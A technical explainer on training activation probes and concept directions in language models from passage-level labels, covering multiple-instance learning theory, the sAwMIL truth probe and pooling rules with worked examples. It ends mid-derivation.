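# Training probes and concept directions from labels that do not say where a concept occurs

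## What a sequence-level label says, and what it leaves out

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations without changing the network. Its usual purpose is to detect a concept in the text the network is processing, such as a topic, an emotion, a false statement or a user's harmful intent. Probes need little extra compute, because a language model computes its activations anyway, and developers use them in products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the monitoring of Google's public Gemini models.

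Probes are trained on labelled examples, and most labels on real text apply to a whole passage, such as "this review is negative" or "this answer contains a fabricated fact." A language model, however, computes a separate activation for every token in the passage. Training a probe from such labels therefore requires a rule for connecting the single label to the many activations. The choice of rule affects how well the probe detects the concept and whether it gives high scores to the right words.

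### Tokens, activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, typically thousands of numbers long, called the token's activation at that layer. Researchers often use activations from only one layer; Kramár and colleagues used a layer in the middle of the model. A passage of n tokens then gives n vectors, x₁ to xₙ.

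A linear probe turns each vector into a single score:

s = w·x + b

Here w is a vector of learned weights, one for each entry of x, and the dot product w·x is the sum of each entry multiplied by its weight. The bias b is a learned constant added to every score. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the score to a probability p, mapping a score of 0 to 0.5 and large positive scores to values near 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for examples with label 1 and −ln(1 − p) for examples with label 0. The loss is highest for predictions that are confident and wrong.

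The weight vector also points in the direction along which the score rises fastest, and researchers call a vector with this role a concept direction. One example is the concept activation vector, which Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe as the vector perpendicular to the boundary that a linear classifier draws between activations from examples with the concept and activations from examples without it. A simpler method, which needs no classifier, subtracts the average activation of the negative texts from the average activation of the positive texts. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for detecting and inducing concepts, use this difference in means for both purposes. Its dot product with a token's activation serves as a detection score. Adding a multiple of it to the activations as the model generates text pushes the output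 towards the concept, a technique known as steering.

### One sentence, one label

Take the sentence "She was furious about it", and suppose that each word is one token. An annotator who has to decide whether the sentence expresses anger gives it the label 1. Suppose further that a partly trained probe assigns the five tokens these probabilities:

| Token | She | was | furious | about | it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
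| Probability of anger | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Nearly all the evidence of anger is in the word "furious", but a positive label means only that anger occurs somewhere in the sentence. A negative label gives more information about individual tokens, because it means that no word in the sentence expresses anger.

The naive default for training on such data is broadcast labelling, which copies the label to every token and treats each copy as true. Wu and colleagues train their linear probe this way. Each token's label records whether the token belongs to a positive or a negative text, and the training loss is the average over tokens. For the five tokens above, the losses are about 3.00, 2.30, 0.22, 2.30 and 3.00, which average 2.16. "Furious" accounts for only 2% of the total. The other 98% comes from four tokens that the probe scored low with good reason, and training pushes their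 scores up.

Broadcast labelling can still produce a working detector. Training raises the scores of words like "she" and "about" in positive texts and lowers them in negative texts, and these effects cancel to the extent that the words' activations are similar in both sets. The probe is left with whatever distinguishes the positive texts, which may not be the concept. If the angry examples are all stories and the others are all computer code, the probe can lower its loss at every token by learning to recognize stories.

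Other researchers avoid false token labels by reducing the passage to one vector before training. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on the activation of each sentence's last token, generally a punctuation mark. Averaging is the other common choice. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues averaged activations over each of their short stories from the 50th token onwards, reasoning that the emotion should be apparent by then.

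Each of these shortcuts relies on an assumption about where the evidence is. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object to reading only the last token when probing for truth. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be true or false until the word "Latvia", and a signal that arises there may weaken or change before the end of a longer text. They conclude that the relevant position is unknown in advance and that the probe has to find it.

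### Why labels cover whole passages

Some labels apply to a whole passage because the property they describe does. For example, grammaticality is a property of a sentence, so a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences has one label per sentence. More often, researchers label whole passages because it costs less than marking where the concept occurs, and the way they now produce labels with language models has strengthened this incentive.

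One way to get a sequence-level label is to have a model grade the finished response. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers used pairs of prompts to encourage and discourage each of 240 character traits, such as "dramatic" or "acerbic", and a judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. They then averaged activations over all the response tokens and subtracted the average for the discouraged responses from the average for the encouraged ones. A score of 90 for "acerbic" does not identify which remarks were acerbic.

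Another method takes the label from the instruction used to generate the text, without grading the result. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write responses that incorporate a given concept, and used the ordinary output of the model under study as negative examples. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so a training set of 144 cost less than a cent and they could cover 500 concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each of 171 emotions. In both cases the instruction applied to the whole text, so the label does too.

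Token-level labels are possible, and a project on fabricated facts gives a good idea of what they take. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had language models write long factual answers. A second model with web search then picked out the names, dates and citations in each answer, looked for evidence on every one, and marked it as supported or not. Each token took the label of the item that contained it. With these labels a linear probe could score every token as the model wrote it, and on Llama-3.3-70B it separated fabricated from genuine items with an AUROC of 0.87. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

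The researchers call this annotation expensive, and it was also noisy. A human annotator agreed with the model's labels on 84% of a sample of 50 items. When the researchers planted 904 known errors in Wikipedia passages, the procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the items they had not changed. Human checking improves such labels but limits their number. For *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT label tokens in works of fiction and then checked every label by hand, which produced 5,088 labelled tokens, or about a dozen pages of a novel.

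Spending more on annotation would not fully remove the difficulty. Obeso and colleagues point out that in the marked span "born in 2002", perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong. The span's single label does not identify that token, so the same problem remains on a smaller scale. Some errors also have no single location. For example, a sentence may name two real people but invent a relationship between them.

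### Three senses of "where the concept is"

A concept's location can mean the words that express it, the tokens from whose activations a probe can recover it, or the positions where changing the activation changes the model's output. Human readers mark the first, so even a flawless annotation would not identify the other two.

The words a reader would mark as expressing a concept can differ from the tokens whose activations encode it, because language models move information between tokens. Models that generate text use causal attention, so each layer can compute a token's activation only from that token and the ones before it. In "She was furious about it", the activation at "it" can therefore carry information about the anger, while the activation at "She" cannot reflect the word "furious". A probe that scores "it" highly may be detecting information that is encoded there, even though a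 reader would not mark "it" as expressing anger.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that a model can store sentiment at commas as well as at the words that express it. They gave Pythia-2.8b, a small language model, stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and measured how strongly the model preferred "excited" to "nervous" as a description of one of the two. A phrase such as "John hates parties" expresses the feeling, and the comma after it has no emotional meaning. They then used activation patching, which replaces internal values from one run of the model with values from another, in this case a run in which the feelings were reversed. Patching the phrases but not the commas reduced the model's preference by 38%, patching only the commas reduced it by 37%, and patching both reduced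 it by 75%.

In a variant with full stops, the punctuation mattered more as the researchers inserted more irrelevant text after each statement. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases with no extra text, and 1.15 times the effect with 22 extra tokens. The models were small and the stories formulaic, but the pattern partly held on real film reviews. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered the model's accuracy by 38 percentage points, and removing it at commas alone lowered it by 18.

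Sofroniew and colleagues found similar evidence in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it two prompts, one saying that a user's marriage had been going "really hard" and the other "really good", each followed by the same sentence about an anniversary party. In the late layers, the score for "happy" still differed on the shared words. The colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, also predicted the reply's emotion better than the punctuation at the end of the user's message did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59), though this comparison used only eight prompts.

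Tokens inside a passage that expresses a concept may encode little of it. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) shows a text with a marked span that expresses joy. A few tokens in the span score very high along the joy direction, but many others are indistinguishable from tokens outside it. For some concepts, the place where the text expresses the concept and the place where the tokens encode it agree fairly well. For example, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that the signal of whether a generated answer was correct was strongest at the exact tokens of the answer.

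Reading a concept from an activation does not show that the activation affects the output. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B prompts with five worked examples of a simple task, such as putting a word in capitals. A classifier identified the task with 100% accuracy from the activation at the last token of the examples. But replacing that activation with one from a different task never made the model switch tasks, at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the activations of all the example tokens at layer 8 made the model switch in up to 96% of trials for some pairs of tasks, but had little or no effect for most pairs. Cheng and Zhang attribute this to the information being spread over many tokens, so that replacing one leaves the rest in place.

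A probe's accuracy at a position does not show whether the model uses the information there. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the image patches that contained objects, but patching those activations changed the model's answer. In the final layers, probes at the same image patches were over 90% accurate, but patching the activations there did not change the answer. Lee and colleagues warn that because a probe is trained separately from the model, it may pick up a correlation that the model does not use. An experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) supports this within a single activation. Removing the components that both the probe and the model's output depended on changed the output substantially more often than removing an equal number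 that only the probe depended on.

### Detection and localization

Can a probe or direction trained from sequence-level labels predict the label of a new passage, and has it located the concept?

Sequence-level labels are enough to test how well a probe or concept direction predicts whether a passage contains a concept. The researcher holds out some labelled passages, combines each passage's token scores into one score, and compares these scores with the labels. Even broadcast labelling does well on this test. Across the 500 concepts of Wu and colleagues, their linear probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.940 and the difference in means reached 0.942. However, a classifier that only counted words, without access to activations, reached 0.914, so the texts were fairly easy to classify.

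Answering the question about location requires marked spans if the aim is to find the words that express the concept, or interventions if the aim is to find the positions that affect the output. A high AUROC on passages cannot replace either. For example, a second probe might give 0.80 to "it" and 0.05 or 0.10 to each of the other four words of "She was furious about it". If the passage score is the highest token score, this probe and the original probe both give the sentence 0.80. If they also give the same score to every other passage, their AUROC is identical.

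## Multiple-instance learning: what sequence labels can and cannot teach about tokens

Multiple-instance learning (MIL) is the problem of learning about the parts of something from a label on the whole. Researchers studied it before they began probing language models. Its theory describes when sequence-level labels are enough to identify which tokens carry a concept, and when no training method could identify them from such labels.

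### Bags and instances

In multiple-instance learning (MIL), the training data consist of bags that each contain several instances, and only the bags have labels. For a probe, a passage is a bag and the activations of its tokens are the instances.

The standard assumption connects the two levels. Each instance has a hidden label yᵢ, which is 1 if the instance has the concept and 0 otherwise, and the bag's label Y is the largest of these:

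Y = max(y₁, ..., yₙ)

A bag is therefore positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive.

A negative label gives much more information about the tokens in a passage than a positive one. The five tokens of "She was furious about it" have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of labels. A negative label leaves only the combination in which every token is 0, while a positive label leaves the other 31. Broadcast labelling therefore makes all its mistakes in positive passages, since every copy of a negative label is correct.

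Some labels fit the assumption by definition. An answer "contains a fabricated fact" exactly when at least one of its facts is fabricated. A review's sentiment label fits less well because it reflects a balance of many phrases, and a negative review can still praise the acting. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) extends the theory to bags whose labels depend on their instances through other rules, such as an average, but the learner has to know the rule in advance.

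### From drug molecules to news articles

*Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) introduced the problem with a story about a locksmith. Every employee in an office has a key chain, and one key on each chain opens the supply room. The employees hand over their chains without saying which key works, and the locksmith has to infer what shape of key opens the door.

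Dietterich and colleagues' real application was drug design. A molecule changes shape as its bonds rotate, and usually only one or a few of its shapes bind to the target. An experiment shows whether the molecule is active, but not which shape was responsible. If the molecule is inactive, none of its shapes bind. They used two sets of 92 and 102 molecules, which people had classified by whether they smelled of musk, and described each shape with 166 measurements. Their algorithms learned a range of permitted values for each relevant measurement. An algorithm that searched for the responsible shapes made 89% correct predictions, much better than one that ignored the ambiguity and tried to fit its ranges around all the shapes of the active molecules.

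Distant supervision, which produces training labels by matching a database to documents, raised a similar difficulty in text. Naradowsky and Riedel (2016) explain in *Represent, Aggregate, and Constrain* that the traditional approach assumes any mention of a database value expresses the value's role in the database. If the database lists 12 deaths in a plane crash, this approach would also label the "12" in "12 rescue workers" as a death count. Naradowsky and Riedel instead combined the scores of all mentions of a value, by taking their maximum or their sum, and computed the training loss on the combined score. A spurious mention could then keep a low score as long as a better one accounted for the label. Their data covered 80 crashes, and the articles about each crash contained more than 2,000 mentions of possible values on average.

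Research on sound has a close equivalent of broadcast labelling, in which the label of a clip is copied to each of its moments. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (McFee, Salamon and Bello, 2018) notes that this can give some moments the wrong label. But it also describes an earlier comparison on music, by Mandel and Ellis, in which the best MIL algorithm did only about as well as copying the labels. Whether the errors matter depends on how they are distributed.

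### How MIL differs from other kinds of imperfect labels

*Neuro-Symbolic Weak Supervision* (Upreti and Belle, 2025) uses a standard division of imperfect labels into incomplete (some examples have no label), inaccurate (some labels are wrong) and inexact (the labels are too coarse). MIL labels are inexact even when all of them are correct.

With random label noise, by contrast, an annotator labels every token but gets, say, 10% of them wrong. These mistakes include both false positives and false negatives and don't depend on the rest of the passage, so they tend to average out over many examples. The mistakes in broadcast labelling are all false positives, and they occur together because one positive label causes every mistake in its passage.

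In partial-label learning, each example comes with a set of candidate labels that includes the true one. An annotator might label "furious" as "anger or fear". The location is known but the concept is uncertain, which is the reverse of MIL.

Learning from label proportions is closer to MIL. The annotator reports the fraction of instances in a bag that are positive, known as the witness rate, without identifying them. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (2014) treats this as MIL with a known witness rate. If the annotator reports that 20% of the tokens in "She was furious about it" express anger, 5 combinations of token labels are possible, compared with 31 if the annotator only labels the sentence positive.

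### When copied labels are harmless

*A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Blum and Kalai, 1998) showed that MIL reduces to ordinary learning with one-sided label noise if every instance in every bag is drawn independently from the same distribution. One-sided noise means that only negative instances are ever mislabeled.

To see why this works, take one instance from each bag and give it the bag's label. A positive instance always receives a 1, because its presence makes the bag positive. A negative instance receives a 0 only if the other r − 1 instances in its bag are also negative. If q is the probability that a randomly drawn instance is negative, this happens with probability

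q^(r − 1)

Suppose that 1% of instances are positive. A negative instance then gets the wrong label about 4% of the time in bags of 5 and about 63% of the time in bags of 100. But this rate is the same for every negative instance, so the noise does not make any of them look more like the concept than the others. Any type of rule that an algorithm can learn efficiently despite one-sided noise can therefore also be learned efficiently from bags.

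The tokens of a passage do not meet this condition. Some words tend to occur together, so "slammed" and "door" are more common in passages that contain "furious". Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, add further dependence by mixing information from earlier tokens into each activation. Sabato and Tishby object more generally that a bag usually describes a complex object with internal structure, so even approximate independence is implausible. The label noise is therefore uneven. "Slammed" receives a wrong positive label much more often than "about" does, and a probe trained on copied labels will tend to score "slammed" higher.

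Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, replaced independence with a weaker condition. For an instance x, they consider the probability that a bag in which x occurs is positive:

c(x) = P(Y = 1 | x)

For a positive instance, c(x) = 1. They require that, for some number γ above 0, c(x) is at most 1 − γ for every negative instance, so each negative instance must occur in negative bags at least a fraction γ of the time.

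This condition helps explain why broadcast labelling often works. A sufficiently flexible classifier trained on copied labels with the cross-entropy loss learns to output c(x). If a dataset has equal numbers of angry and calm passages, and "about" is equally common in both, the classifier gives "about" a probability near 0.5. It gives "furious" a probability near 1. The probability for "about" is far too high as an estimate of whether it expresses anger, but "furious" is correctly ranked above it. Doran and Ray predicted that ordinary classifiers trained this way could rank both bags and instances well, and experiments on 55 datasets supported the prediction. A linear probe is less flexible and may not be able to reproduce c(x), so the guarantee applies to it only approximately.

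The size of γ determines how much data the learner needs. In Doran and Ray's theorem, the number of examples sufficient to learn an accurate rule for instances grows in proportion to

(1/(εγ)) × (V log(1/(εγ)) + log(1/δ))

Here ε is the error rate the researcher will tolerate on instances, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and V measures the flexibility of the classifier. For a linear probe, V is one more than the number of entries in an activation. Halving γ slightly more than doubles the requirement, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 0.

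### When labels cannot identify the concept

At γ = 0, some negative instance never occurs in a negative bag, and more data of the same kind may not help. The argument has three premises:

1. The learner sees the instances in each bag and the bag's label, and has no other information about the instances' labels.
2. A rule for instances predicts that a bag is positive if the rule accepts at least one instance in it.
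3. Two features, A and B, occur together in every positive bag, and neither occurs in any negative bag.

A rule that accepts A and a rule that accepts B then make the same correct prediction for every bag. Comparing predictions with labels therefore cannot distinguish the rules, whatever the training method and however many bags of this kind the researcher collects. Training may still produce one of them, but only because of the learner's bias, for example towards the feature that is easier to separate with a linear boundary.

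Doran and Ray give the example of learning to recognize spoons from labelled photographs. If every photograph of a spoon also shows a fork, and no other photograph shows a fork, a learner cannot tell from the labels which object they refer to. A photograph of a fork without a spoon, labelled negative, would rule out the fork.

The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a company trains a probe to detect anger in customers' messages, but all the angry messages in its data demand a refund and none of the calm ones mention refunds. The first two messages in the table are examples of such data, and adding messages like the last two could help.

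| Message | True label | Rule: anger words | Rule: "refund" | Rule: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am furious. Refund me now. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| My parcel arrived today. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I am furious about the delay. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Please refund me, it was the wrong size. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The angry message that doesn't mention a refund shows that "refund" is not the whole concept, but it still fits a rule that accepts either anger words or "refund". Only the calm request for a refund eliminates both wrong rules. To prevent this confusion, a researcher should therefore look for negative passages that contain the suspected distractor.

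In a language model with causal attention, two passages that begin with the same words but have different labels can fully determine the labels of the tokens before the evidence. "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is in Estonia" have identical activations on "Riga is in". If the concept is truth, the false sentence is a negative bag that contains these activations, so they cannot be what makes the true sentence positive.

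Tokens that come after the evidence are much harder to exclude. To show that the activation at "it" in "She was furious about it" is negative, a researcher would need a calm passage that produces the same activation. But the activation depends on the preceding text, and a passage with the same preceding text would contain "furious" and be positive. Sequence-level labels therefore do not train a probe to score "it" low, even if the purpose is to find the words a reader would mark.

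### Accuracy on passages and accuracy on tokens

A rule that is accurate on instances is also fairly accurate on bags. Doran and Ray prove that if the rule labels a bag positive whenever it accepts at least one instance in the bag, its error rate on bags is at most its error rate on instances times the size of the largest bag. This guarantee is loose for long passages, since with 200 tokens per passage and an error rate of 0.1% per token, up to 20% of the passages could be misclassified.

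There is no such guarantee in the other direction, and accuracy on instances can differ greatly from accuracy on bags. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, a survey of the field, consider a classifier that misclassifies 1% of the instances in each negative bag. It is 99% accurate on negative instances and 0% accurate on negative bags. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* points out that if a classifier misses an instance in a positive bag, the bag still gets the right label as long as the classifier labels another instance in it positive, rightly or wrongly. Training for accuracy on bags therefore penalizes false alarms in negative bags heavily and missed instances in positive bags very little. One remedy that Carbonneau and colleagues describe is to choose the classifier's threshold by counting each positive bag as a single unit but counting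 negative instances individually.

The theory is most encouraging about detection. Sabato and Tishby show that the number of labelled bags needed to learn to classify new bags grows only logarithmically with bag size, without assuming that instances are independent. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens per passage therefore roughly doubles the bound on the number of labels. They also show how to turn any efficient learning algorithm that handles one-sided errors into an efficient algorithm for bags. But they state that it is not possible in general to find an accurate rule for instances from labelled bags. In their counterexample, every bag has both a positive and a negative instance, so all the labels are positive and don't show which instance is which.

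In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, Jang and Kwon (2024) looked for conditions under which a neural network that can learn to classify bags also learns to classify instances. They require that the lowest possible error on bags equal a weighted sum of the lowest possible errors on the individual instances, with weights that add up to 1. If the instances are independent, a plain sum is enough. They also require the network to score each instance using only that instance's features. A network that scores the instances separately and then weights the scores meets this requirement, but one that merges the instances into one vector before classifying them does not.

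Their experiments used synthetic bags of handwritten digits. TransMIL, a network in which instances exchange information through attention layers, had an AUROC of 0.96 on bags and 0.54 on instances, barely better than guessing. A network that scored each instance separately before applying learned weights had an AUROC of 0.95 on both.

Jang and Kwon also prove that the guarantee fails if an instance's features contain information about its neighbours or its position. They tested this on synthetic time series by scoring how well the network ranked the relevant moments. The score fell from 0.676 to 0.523 when the features for the predictions came from a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next. It rose to 0.714 when the recurrent network influenced only the weights.

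A language model's activations mix in context and position in this way, so Jang and Kwon's guarantee does not cover a probe meant to find the words that express a concept. Such a probe may still work, since a guarantee has to hold for every possible dataset and a particular dataset may be easier.

Meeting the equality also doesn't guarantee success. In the photographs of forks and spoons, a perfect spoon detector makes no errors on bags or instances, so both sides of the equality are zero. But the learner still has no reason to prefer it to a fork detector. The learner also needs some version of Doran and Ray's condition, that negative instances occur in negative bags too.

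### sAwMIL, a multiple-instance probe for truth

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied MIL to language models with a probe called sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning). "Sparse" refers to the expectation that only a few tokens in each statement carry the signal. The probe sorts statements into true, false and neither, where "neither" covers statements about things the model cannot know. It consists of three linear probes, each separating one class from the other two. Each statement is a bag that contains the activations of all its tokens at one layer. For the probe that detects truth, true statements are the positive bags and the rest are negative.

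Each of the three probes is a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained to separate two classes by the widest margin. Ordinary SVM training penalizes positive examples that score below 1 and negative examples that score above −1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train their probes in three stages, adapting a method that Bunescu and Mooney published in 2007.

In the first stage, every token in a negative bag must score at most −1, because its label is certain. A positive bag of n tokens has only one requirement, which applies to the average score of its tokens:

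average score ≥ (2 − n)/n

The threshold is the average score when one token scores 1 and the other n − 1 score −1. For five tokens it is −0.6, and for 100 tokens it is −0.98. A long statement can therefore meet the requirement even if nearly all its tokens have negative scores.

In the second stage, the SVM scores every token from the positive bags, and the highest-scoring ones receive a positive label. The researchers choose in advance what fraction to accept. They also apply a mask that restricts positive labels to the part of the statement that determines whether it is true. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" can receive a positive label. All other tokens become negative.

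The third stage no longer uses the bags and trains an ordinary SVM on these new token labels. Another small model then converts the scores of the three trained probes into probabilities for true, false and neither.

Conformal prediction decides when these probabilities are clear enough to use. It gives each candidate label y a score for how poorly the label fits, where p(y) is the probability of that label and p(other) is the highest probability among the remaining labels:

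(1 − (p(y) − p(other)))/2

If the probabilities for true, false and neither are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the scores are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.8. Conformal prediction compares these with the scores of correct labels on held-out statements and keeps the labels whose scores are not unusually high. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad set it to keep the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, provided that the new statements resemble the held-out ones. The probe abstains unless exactly one label is kept. This step handles uncertainty about the label, while the earlier stages find the relevant tokens.

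The researchers tested sAwMIL on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three datasets that cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For the "neither" class they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They scored sAwMIL and an SVM trained only on each statement's last token by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. sAwMIL scored higher in 46 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset. The two exceptions were chat models tested on word definitions, where the two probes scored about the same.

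The comparison was demanding for the last-token SVM because the researchers ran it on every token, including earlier ones it had never trained on, and took the class with the highest score anywhere in the statement. When they applied both probes to the last token alone, they performed comparably. The comparison therefore supports training on all the tokens when the relevant position is unknown, but it does not show that the last token lacks the information.

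sAwMIL's score also depends on whether abstentions are included. Probes trained on city locations had an average coefficient of 0.63 on the other two datasets across all statements, and 0.82 when the researchers excluded those on which the probes abstained.

In examples from Llama-3-8B, the trained sAwMIL probes responded only to tokens in the part of the statement that determines whether it is true, while the last-token SVM sometimes gave high scores to words such as "this" and "is". However, the mask had already limited which tokens could be positive during training. To find out whether sequence-level labels are enough to locate the signal, researchers would have to train the probe without the mask.

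## Fixed pooling rules: maximum, mean, noisy-OR and soft minimum

A pooling rule combines the token scores into one value for the passage, and the training loss compares only that value with the label. This avoids the false token labels that broadcast labelling produces. A fixed rule is a formula that the researcher chooses in advance, whereas an attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.

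During training, the pooling rule determines which tokens' scores rise and fall, and so what the probe learns to respond to. After training, it affects how passages rank.

### Seven rules applied to one sentence

The table applies seven common rules to "She was furious about it", whose tokens have probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 and 0.05. In the formulas, pᵢ is the probability for token i, sᵢ is its score before the sigmoid, and n is the number of tokens.

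| Rule | Formula | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max pᵢ | 0.80 |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ pᵢ | 0.22 |
| Top-k mean, k = 2 | mean of the k highest pᵢ | 0.45 |
| Linear softmax | Σ pᵢ² / Σ pᵢ | 0.60 |
| Exponential softmax | Σ pᵢ exp(pᵢ) / Σ exp(pᵢ) | 0.32 |
| Log-sum-exp, r = 1 | σ((1/r) ln((1/n) Σ exp(r sᵢ))) | 0.46 |
| Noisy-OR | 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) | 0.85 |

The maximum follows from the standard MIL assumption that a passage is positive if at least one token is. The mean suits labels that reflect how much of a passage has the concept, and the top-k mean lies between the two. Both softmax rules are weighted averages that give more weight to higher-scoring tokens. Linear softmax weights each token by its probability, so "furious" counts 16 times as much as "she". Exponential softmax weights each token by exp(p), which only ranges from 1 to 2.72, so "furious" counts about twice as much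 as "she" and the result stays close to the mean.

Log-sum-exp pools the token scores before the sigmoid. The pooled score is at most the highest token score and no more than ln(n)/r below it, so a larger r brings the result closer to the maximum. Raising r from 1 to 5 increases the sentence's value from 0.46 to 0.74. Pinheiro and Collobert (2014), in *From Image-level to Pixel-level Labeling with Convolutional Networks*, used this rule to learn which pixels belong to an object from labels on whole images. Their method resembled probing because they kept the first layers of an existing network fixed and trained four new layers on top.

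Noisy-OR is the probability that at least one token has the concept, if the tokens are independent. The chance that none of the five tokens has it is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.15, so noisy-OR gives 0.85. Viola, Platt and Zhang built a training method for image detectors on loss functions of this kind in *Multiple Instance Boosting for Object Detection*, and it improved the detection rate by a factor of up to 1.6. The product of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to represent, as *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) points out. Adding the logarithms of the factors avoids this.

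A researcher can choose a different threshold for each rule, so the values in the table are not comparable across rules. Detection depends on how each rule ranks passages. For example, a second sentence might have five tokens that each have a probability of 0.30. The mean scores it higher than the original sentence (0.30 against 0.22), while the maximum scores it much lower (0.30 against 0.80). Noisy-OR gives the two nearly the same value (0.83 and 0.85), because several weak signals can add up to a strong one.

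Some labels mean "most of this" and not "some of this". *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning* (2015) deals with images of many cells, which experts label by what has happened to the majority of the cells. Its noisy-AND rule keeps the pooled probability low until the mean probability m passes a threshold b:

P = [σ(a(m − b)) − σ(−ab)] / [σ(a(1 − b)) − σ(−ab)]

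The constant a sets how sharply P rises, and training learns a separate b for each class. Subtracting and dividing by the constant terms makes P equal 0 when m is 0 and 1 when m is 1. With a = 10 and b = 0.5, the sentence about the furious woman gets a P of only 0.05, because most of its words do not express anger.

### Pooling scores or pooling activations

All these rules are forms of score pooling, which scores each token and then combines the results. Vector pooling combines the activations into one vector and scores that vector once. For a linear probe and the mean, the order makes no difference:

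(1/n) Σ (w·xᵢ + b) = w·((1/n) Σ xᵢ) + b

A researcher who trains a linear probe on averaged activations can therefore apply it to single tokens, and the token scores will average to the passage score. The equality holds only before the sigmoid. The five scores in the example average −1.78, which corresponds to a probability of 0.14, while the five probabilities average 0.22.

With the maximum, it matters whether pooling comes before or after scoring. Suppose two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the probe has w = (1, −1) and b = 0. The token scores are 3 and −3, so score pooling gives 3. Vector pooling takes the maximum of each entry, which gives (3, 3). Neither token has this activation, and its score is 0. With w = (1, 1), both tokens score 3, but the pooled vector scores 6.

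*AnyBottle* (2026), a method for choosing a small set of concepts for a prediction task, combines the two kinds of pooling. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a list of candidate concepts with their strengths. For each concept, it keeps the highest strength across all tokens in the text, which is score pooling for a single concept. But the values in the resulting list may come from different tokens, so a predictor trained on it has no information about whether two concepts occurred at the same word or 50 words apart.

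### Which tokens a positive label pushes up

Gradient descent trains a probe by adjusting its weights in small steps that reduce the loss. For each token, the negative gradient −∂L/∂s measures how strongly a step pushes the score s up (if positive) or down (if negative). The change in the weight vector w is proportional to the sum of the token activations, each multiplied by its token's negative gradient. Because all tokens share w, a step that changes one token's score generally changes the others too.

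The next table gives the pushes for the example sentence when its label is positive and the loss is −ln P.

| Rule | "She", "it" | "was", "about" | "furious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast labelling | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Mean | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.15 |
| Exponential softmax | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Log-sum-exp, r = 1 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.50 |
| Noisy-OR | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Linear softmax | −0.04 | −0.05 | +0.24 |
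| Maximum | 0 | 0 | +0.20 |

Every pooling rule in the table reverses the order seen under broadcast labelling and pushes hardest on "furious". Even the mean does this, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at very low probabilities, so changing the score of "she" would barely change the pooled value.

For noisy-OR, the push follows from three derivatives:

1. The pooled probability changes with a token's probability at the rate ∂P/∂pₜ = (1 − P)/(1 − pₜ), the product of the factors for all the other tokens.
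2. The token's probability changes with its score at the rate pₜ(1 − pₜ), which is the slope of the sigmoid.
3. The loss −ln P changes with P at the rate −1/P.

Multiplying them and reversing the sign gives a push of

pₜ(1 − P)/P

The factor (1 − P)/P is the same for every token in the passage, so each token's push is proportional to its current probability. The token with the highest probability early in training therefore gets the largest push, whether or not it is a witness token. All the pushes shrink toward zero as P approaches 1, even if no single token has a high probability.

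Linear softmax is the only rule in the table that pushes some tokens down. Its derivative is

∂P/∂pₜ = (2pₜ − P)/Σ pᵢ

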